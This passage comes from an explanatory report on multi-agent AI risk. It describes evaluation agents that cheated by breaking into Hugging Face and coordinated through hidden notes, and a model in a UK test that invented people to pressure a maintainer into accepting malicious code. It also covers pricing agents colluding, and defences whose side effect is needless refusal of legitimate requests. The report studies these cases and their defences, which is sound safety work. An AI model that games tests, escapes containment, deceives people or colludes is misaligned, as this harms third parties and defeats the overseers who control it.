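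The reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to understand the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents they sampled. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators warn that the two motives were hard to tell apart. The difference matters for test design because hiding the answers wouldn't have removed the motive that Wijk and colleagues consider more important.

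OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from peers to occur together. But the grouping seems less exceptional than the break-in, because OpenAI's own chronology shows that agents had been leaving each other notes since May, beginning with one about a protein file rather than a hacking test.

Missing safeguards made the attack easier. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and action reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the product's instructions and software cut the tendency to break into systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but they didn't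 test this. The break-in rate in these tests is therefore a poor guide to the rate among customers' agents. But the experiments measured break-ins, and a filter for cyberattacks might not catch an agent that leaves a polite note for another agent.

### Contact between separate runs in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a smaller incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

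In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

Here too, agents from separate runs made contact. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. This was much more limited than a coordinator with hundreds of assignments. But it involved another company's model and a different meeting place, so this kind of contact doesn't require OpenAI's training or its shared software store.

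The British case also weakens the idea that impossible tasks are to blame. A mistake in some prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that they had to go beyond the challenge's limits to solve it. AISI thinks this probably encouraged them to break the rules. But agents also misbehaved in other runs, where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

In its first report, AISI couldn't yet say whether Mythos 5 had thought the people it deceived were part of a simulation. It also cautioned that it had seen only a few events, under very specific conditions. In October 2026, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model pursued the attack on the software project. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts itself.

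Nobody knows how common contact between separate runs is. After four other incidents in which Claude reached the internet during cyber tests, Anthropic scanned a large set of its own transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged and found no further case as serious as those four. But the scan could have missed agents that left each other notes in an internal store, as OpenAI's did.

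### Did acting as a group make them more capable?

Anthropic has compared agents working together with agents working alone, on a task similar to those OpenAI's agents had, but with permission. In the group, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and they could talk on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The agents working alone searched parts of the code that Anthropic assigned them. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

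| | Group with a forum | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | about 5 | 3.2 |

The group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the separate agents, but it used about four times as many tokens. It could also search anywhere, while Anthropic confined the separate agents to the core code, and roughly half of the group's findings lay outside that code. Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient at finding flaws in the core code. That comparison slightly understates the group's efficiency, because its 27 million tokens include those it spent searching elsewhere.

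Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because only 12 findings overlapped. But those 12 were more than half of what the separate agents found, so the separate agents would have added only nine flaws to the group's results. The choice of model also made a large difference, since a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. But most of the group's advantage could have come from the freedom to choose where to look. To find out, Anthropic would need to give 45 agents the same budget and freedom to search, but no forum.

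In the OpenAI incident, the group had a clear advantage over a single agent because when an agent crashes its own machine, it learns nothing from the experiment, but the others can. Wijk and colleagues think the board made possible several things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. The board also spread discoveries quickly. One agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first serious flaw, and within hours hundreds of others were building on its work.

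The group also wasted a lot of effort. Agents confidently predicted when their machines would next reset, based on very few cases, and others changed their plans because of these predictions, which were wrong. Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July, the board's members still hadn't found a general way to pass ExploitGym, although they had known how to produce the right flags since the first night.

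## Which defences have been tested, who can apply them, and what do they cost?

OpenAI ran every agent involved in the July break-in, so it could change its own servers, training and rules afterwards. The office manager cannot change how a furniture dealer's agent is trained or run, so she relies on defences that other people must adopt, such as fines for collusion or verified identities. Some defences also make honest agents less useful.

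### Making collusion unprofitable

A penalty deters a self-interested agent only if the agent expects the penalty to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. If G is the gain, p the probability of detection and S the penalty, then pS must exceed G. If a regulator detects one violation in five, deterring a violation that gains the agent 10 requires a penalty above 50. The chair dealers each gain $250 a week by keeping the price at $100, so at the same detection rate, deterring them would require a penalty of more than $1,250 per dealer for each week of collusion.

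Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence, because an agent that may be fined even when it obeys has less reason to obey. Suppose the regulator also fines honest sellers 10% of the time. Collusion then raises the chance of a fine only from 10% to 20%, so the penalty must exceed 100 instead of 50 to deter it.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested fines in a Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two sellers each made two products, one at a cost of 40 a unit and the other at 50. Under competition, each would put about 64% of its output into the product it makes more cheaply. Colluding sellers can divide the market, each leaving one product almost entirely to its rival. The paper classed a run as severe collusion if, for example, a seller put more than about 84% of its output into one product.

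The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the prompt banned collusion, and one with enforcement. The enforcement followed a "governance graph", a public list of the standings a seller can have and the events that move it between them. Ordinary software checked public sales data for signs of collusion. A suspected seller received a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a temporary suspension. It could earn back its good standing.

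Each condition had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in uniform and mixed pairs.

| Condition | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforcement | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, and mixing models made no clear difference. The ban alone had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. But a written ban can evidently work in a different market. In Keppo's pricing experiment, telling agents on the same model to avoid collusion had brought prices almost down to cost.

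The fines roughly fit the deterrence condition. If the sellers divided the market completely and produced the monopoly quantity, each would earn 1,800 a round instead of about 1,444, a gain of 356. The lowest fine would be 35% of 1,800, or 630, which is enough if the software detects the collusion at least 56% of the time. The highest fine would be the full 1,800, which is enough at a detection rate of only 20%.

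But the threat alone didn't deter the sellers. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted against at least one seller in 81 of the 90 runs. The signs of market division used to assess sellers were also much the same as those the researchers used to measure success, so agents could have learned to avoid those signs without competing harder.

The experiment also does not show that customers benefited. Total profit was 16% lower with enforcement than without rules, but the fines account for part of the drop. The paper also reports that profits without rules were 26.6 times the competitive level. That figure compares the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round, so it does not measure overcharging.

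In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) directly measured the prices that two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set over 300 rounds. The market was the same kind as Keppo's, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. Garra compared a prompt instructing agents not to undermine profitability with a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds.

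| Measure | Prompt stressing profitability | Prompt mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | $1.58 | $1.45 |
| Deductions from profit | $1.51 | $1.43 |
| A third seller with random prices | $1.33 | $1.29 |

On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, agents told to protect profits scored 0.57 without any measure, 0.24 with the warning and 0.08 with the deductions. The deductions grew with how much a seller had overcharged and how far market prices were above the competitive level. Agents saw only that their profits were lower. Garra searched the agents' notes and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, so they seem to have learned from their results rather than from fear of a fine.

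Theory also supports making the penalty grow with the overcharge. In a model of human cartels that Garra draws on, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price the cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine doesn't. A cartel that expects the same fine at any price has little reason to choose a lower price.

These results are preliminary, since Garra used one model and ran each combination only seven times. The regulator needed to know the competitive and monopoly prices, which Garra could calculate from the simulation's demand formula but a real regulator would have to estimate. A real regulator's deductions would also penalise sellers who had merely misjudged demand, as well as colluders.

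The third seller lowered prices most, to below $1.38, the competitive level for a market with such a seller. But someone would have to run a real business to copy this. Changing the prompt was far cheaper, and agents with the second prompt priced below the competitive level without any regulation. However, sellers write their own prompts and would have no reason to choose that one.

### Who pays when an agent has no money?

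In both experiments, a penalty reduced a number that the agent had been told to maximise. An agent in a real market usually owns nothing, so the money for a penalty has to come from its principal or from a deposit.

If a regulator announces a fine of 50 but can collect only 20, the fine is really 20, and a violation that gains 10 is worth committing unless the regulator detects more than half of all violations. A marketplace could solve this by holding a deposit of more than 50 from each seller, but this would also burden honest small dealers, who would have to tie up money they may need for stock.

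Making the principal liable removes the need for the deposit and gives the principal a reason to supervise the agent. But liability and suspensions both depend on a reliable way to link agents to the people behind them. Without one, a court wouldn't know whom to collect from, and a dealer whose agent is banned for a week could register a new one within minutes.

### Binding agents to their principals

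Reid and colleagues recommend agent identities with "principal binding", which let a site recognise when several agents belong to the same person or organisation. They also suggest proof of personhood, which limits each person to one root credential. In the earlier example, a dealer's twenty false reviews raised its rating from 2 stars to 4.4. If the site could tell that all twenty came from one principal and counted them as one review, the rating would rise only to 2.5.

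Verifying identities doesn't stop a dealer from paying strangers to lend it their credentials, or an attacker from taking over agents that belong to honest people. Attackers can also target the register itself. Reid and colleagues therefore add a third measure, which is to look for clusters of accounts that behave alike. The Moltbook studies showed that this evidence is uncertain, because accounts with different owners can post the same text.

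Identity schemes also reduce people's privacy. If the office manager's agents used one credential everywhere, a furniture site and a pharmacy could combine their records about her. The register could reduce this risk by giving her only one pseudonym per site and a different one on each. But a dealer banned from one marketplace could then start afresh on another, unless the register shared the ban with the second. The register would also still link every pseudonym to a real identity, so a leak could be much worse than Moltbook's.

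Privacy rules can also limit enforcement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that legal and privacy constraints restrict central record-keeping when agents belong to different organisations. An investigator may need those records to find colluding sellers.

Shared standards are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose topics include agent security and identity. In August, Reid and colleagues wrote that the identity registers and reputation systems agents would need on the open internet were not yet widely established.

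### Forms instead of free text

Other defences change the messages agents exchange. In a structured handoff, one agent fills in a fixed form for the next instead of writing a paragraph. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's assistant for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes on an accurate summary that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent would have seen that both fields were empty and asked for the details.

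Reid and colleagues rank this among the most valuable technical measures for a company that runs all its own agents. They cite a study that attributes about one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. That figure doesn't show how many of these failures a form would prevent.

A form doesn't ensure that the information in it is true. It can also hide a disagreement about meaning. A buyer's agent may enter Friday as a "deadline", meaning that the chairs should arrive by then, while the dealer's agent may plan to send them that day. Both messages would pass an automatic check.

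Reid and colleagues also recommend labelling each piece of information with its origin and keeping the label as the information moves between agents. In the note that the buyer's agent wrote about a dealer, a label would have shown the budgeting agent that the claim came from the dealer. It would also have helped the manager find every later document that relied on the claim.

### Finding and removing a hostile group

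Forms and labels do little against agents that deliberately support one another's false claims. In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against such groups. Teams of five agents, two of them attackers, discussed maths, programming and general-knowledge questions for up to three rounds. A classical agreement procedure with unsigned messages needs at least seven participants to withstand two liars, so these teams were too small for its guarantee.

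The attackers either endorsed each other's wrong answers, worked together to discredit one teammate, or disputed everything the other agents proposed. These coordinated attacks misled the teams 43% to 54% of the time on average, depending on the model and the method. Two attackers working separately succeeded 27% to 47% of the time.

GroupGuard first classifies each message as support, a challenge or neutral information, and uses the results to map who supports whom. It looks for close-knit groups that attack outsiders and for individuals under concentrated attack. It then sends suspected agents test questions designed to draw different answers from attackers and honest agents. Finally, it blocks all outgoing messages from agents it judges to be attackers.

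The defence's average detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88%. It beat G-Safeguard, which must first be trained on labelled examples, in eight of nine comparisons, though never by more than 2.4 percentage points. It used 2,826 tokens per question, compared with about 4,600 for another defence, AutoDefense.

These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because with two attackers among five agents, a detector that labelled every agent honest would be right about 60% of them. In one test, the map of support and challenges reached only 63.4% by itself, and 83.2% with the test questions added. The system tunes those questions in a simulation where the hostile agents are already labelled, so they may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of attacker.

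Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could avoid detection by imitating normal conversation. Honest agents could also look suspicious, because several agents that agree with each other and challenge another agent's mistake produce much the same pattern as a conspiracy.

Errors would matter more in a large population with few attackers. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 agents, ten of them hostile, and a detector judges each agent correctly 85% of the time. It would catch eight or nine attackers but also flag about 149 honest agents. Cutting off every flagged agent would mostly punish honest ones, so the marketplace would need a further check or a way to appeal.

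Another approach is to help affected agents recover. *Cowpox* proposes a distributed defence for agents that process images and text. The defence limits the expected number of infections and raises the rate of recovery. In the earlier outbreak calculation, faster recovery was enough to make the infection die out.

### The security tax

An agent can also protect itself by becoming more suspicious, but it may then refuse legitimate requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) named this loss of cooperation in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* and tried to measure it.

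Researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents that used OpenAI models from 2024. Once the agents had started work, an attacker gave one of them an order that would cause an explosion if the team carried it out. Some agents had general safety instructions. Others had a "vaccine", a false memory of having received a different malicious message and handled it safely. Passive versions of both defences taught agents to refuse harmful orders, while active versions also taught them to stop the orders from spreading.

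| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

Each figure covers five models with 36 runs each, so the active vaccine reduced the number of explosions from 42 to 18. Results differed widely between models. With GPT-4o mini, half of the runs ended in an explosion both without a defence and with the passive vaccine, but only 14% did with the active vaccine.

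The researchers also tested whether the defences made agents refuse harmless instructions, which counting explosions would not show. They gave unusual but harmless instructions to 30 agents in the middle of ordinary projects. Agents with defences tended to accept fewer of these instructions, although this trade-off between security and cooperation appeared only with some models.

The test measured whether agents accepted odd requests, not whether the laboratory did worse research. Refusing could be sensible if the agent could not confirm where a request came from. But agents that refuse anything unfamiliar would work badly with others. In the hidden-profile experiments, for example, often only one agent knew the fact that should have decided the vote.

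Whether a defence is worth using despite its side effects depends on how common and how damaging attacks are. Suppose an attacker targets one task in 1,000, and a defence prevents harm in 13.3% of those attacks, as the active vaccine did. Suppose it also causes needless refusals in 5% of the other tasks, a number invented for this example. For every 1,000 tasks, the defence would prevent 0.133 successful attacks and cause about 50 needless refusals. It would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than about 375 times as much damage as a needless refusal. That might be the case in a chemistry laboratory but not for an agent that books meeting rooms.

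Rearranging a team doesn't reliably avoid the problem, since Hagag and colleagues found no arrangement of roles and connections that was safe everywhere.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

Many defences can be built into the computers that agents run on, without making the agents more suspicious. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that conventional security controls are often based on the assumption that an AI system runs briefly, does a narrow job or has a person watching it. None of these assumptions held for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

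OpenAI tried a narrow repair before the break-in. When it rebuilt its software store on 5 and 6 July, it removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the routes that agents had abused and restricted the requests they could send. Agents soon found another way to leave notes there. Separate logins make it easier to trace an action to one agent and limit what a stolen login allows, but they don't stop agents from communicating through a service they can all still change.

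The plan that OpenAI published in August therefore relies on several barriers:

- High-risk agents run in virtual machines, which separate them from the computer underneath.
- One set of network controls surrounds each agent's environment, and an independent set protects the wider cluster of machines.
- High-risk agents can't reach the internet directly or through another service, although some may read it through a controlled store of copied pages.
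- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.
- Automated tests look for weaknesses in these barriers, using OpenAI's own models.

Using several barriers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three barriers that each fail independently one time in ten will all fail together one time in 1,000. But if a flaw in one shared service, such as OpenAI's software store, lets an agent past all three, they could fail together as often as that service fails.

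OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and changed how staff respond to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. In June, responders found the message board but the staff on call let the test continue, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

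OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded the system with that incident in mind, so this is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains models. It plans to penalise cheating more consistently and to train agents to resist messages from unverified channels. Agents had learned during training to improvise ways of communicating, and these changes address that cause, which network barriers do not. The company has not yet shown how well the new training works.

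These measures slow down research. Agents need software packages and reference material for many legitimate tasks, and each exception that allows access to these creates another possible way out. A false alarm that staff can't clear in time also stops an experiment. OpenAI can accept these drawbacks because it benefits directly from avoiding another break-in, and it doesn't need anyone else's permission.

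### How control shrinks outside a single organisation

The three tiers that Reid and colleagues use to sort deployments show who has that freedom. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned their framework and released it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. The tier depends on the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact:

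- Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and use shared infrastructure, as sellers do on a marketplace.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

A company can easily misjudge its tier. If it designs a customer service agent to talk to people, it may assume that it controls every agent in the system. But if a customer sends their own agent, the company can't inspect or correct that agent.

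Suppose the office manager's buying agent receives a message with a hidden instruction and places a bad order. Her options depend on whether the message came from another of her agents, a dealer's agent on the marketplace, or an unknown agent on the open web.

| Possible response | Her own agent | Dealer's agent on a marketplace | Unknown agent on the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what her buying agent can do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
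| Require a fixed message format | Yes | If the marketplace enforces one | Only by refusing other messages |
| Examine the sender's records | Yes | If the agreement allows it | No |
| Stop the sender from acting | Yes | The marketplace can suspend it | No, she can only block it |
| Reverse the order | Often, if it is still internal | Through the dispute procedure | Only if the other side agrees |

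If the message came from the manager's own agent, she can restore earlier files, change the agent's model or shut it down, so she doesn't need fines.

On the marketplace, she and the dealer each control their own agents, and neither can see all of the other's records. The company that runs the marketplace has to provide the controls they lack. It can enforce message formats, verify identities, hold deposits and suspend accounts. Reid and colleagues also suggest that the agreement require joint tests, define important terms and set out how to resolve disputes. Anti-collusion penalties fit best here, since the company can see every seller's prices and collect the penalties. But if it earns a percentage of each sale, it may have little reason to use that power, because higher prices can raise its income.

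On the open web, the manager can restrict her agent to a narrow set of actions and treat every message as untrustworthy. This makes the agent safer but less useful. Reid and colleagues suggest instead that agents deal only with others that can prove they follow the same voluntary standards. The agents would in effect form a small federation whenever they met, but they would need identity registers and reputation systems, which mostly don't exist yet.

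Limiting an agent's permissions is the only response in the table that the manager can always apply by herself. It caps what a deceived agent can spend or disclose, but it doesn't stop a dealer from lying or two dealers from colluding.

Owners may also spend too little on defences that mostly protect others. Suppose a filter costs the manager $100 and would prevent $60 of losses to her business and $20 to each of five other businesses that deal with her agents. The filter is worth $160 to the group, but she would lose $40 by buying it. If one organisation ran all six businesses, it would buy the filter. A marketplace could require the filter for entry or share the cost among its members. On the open web, the other five could refuse to deal with her agents until she installed the filter, but only if her agents could reliably prove it was installed.
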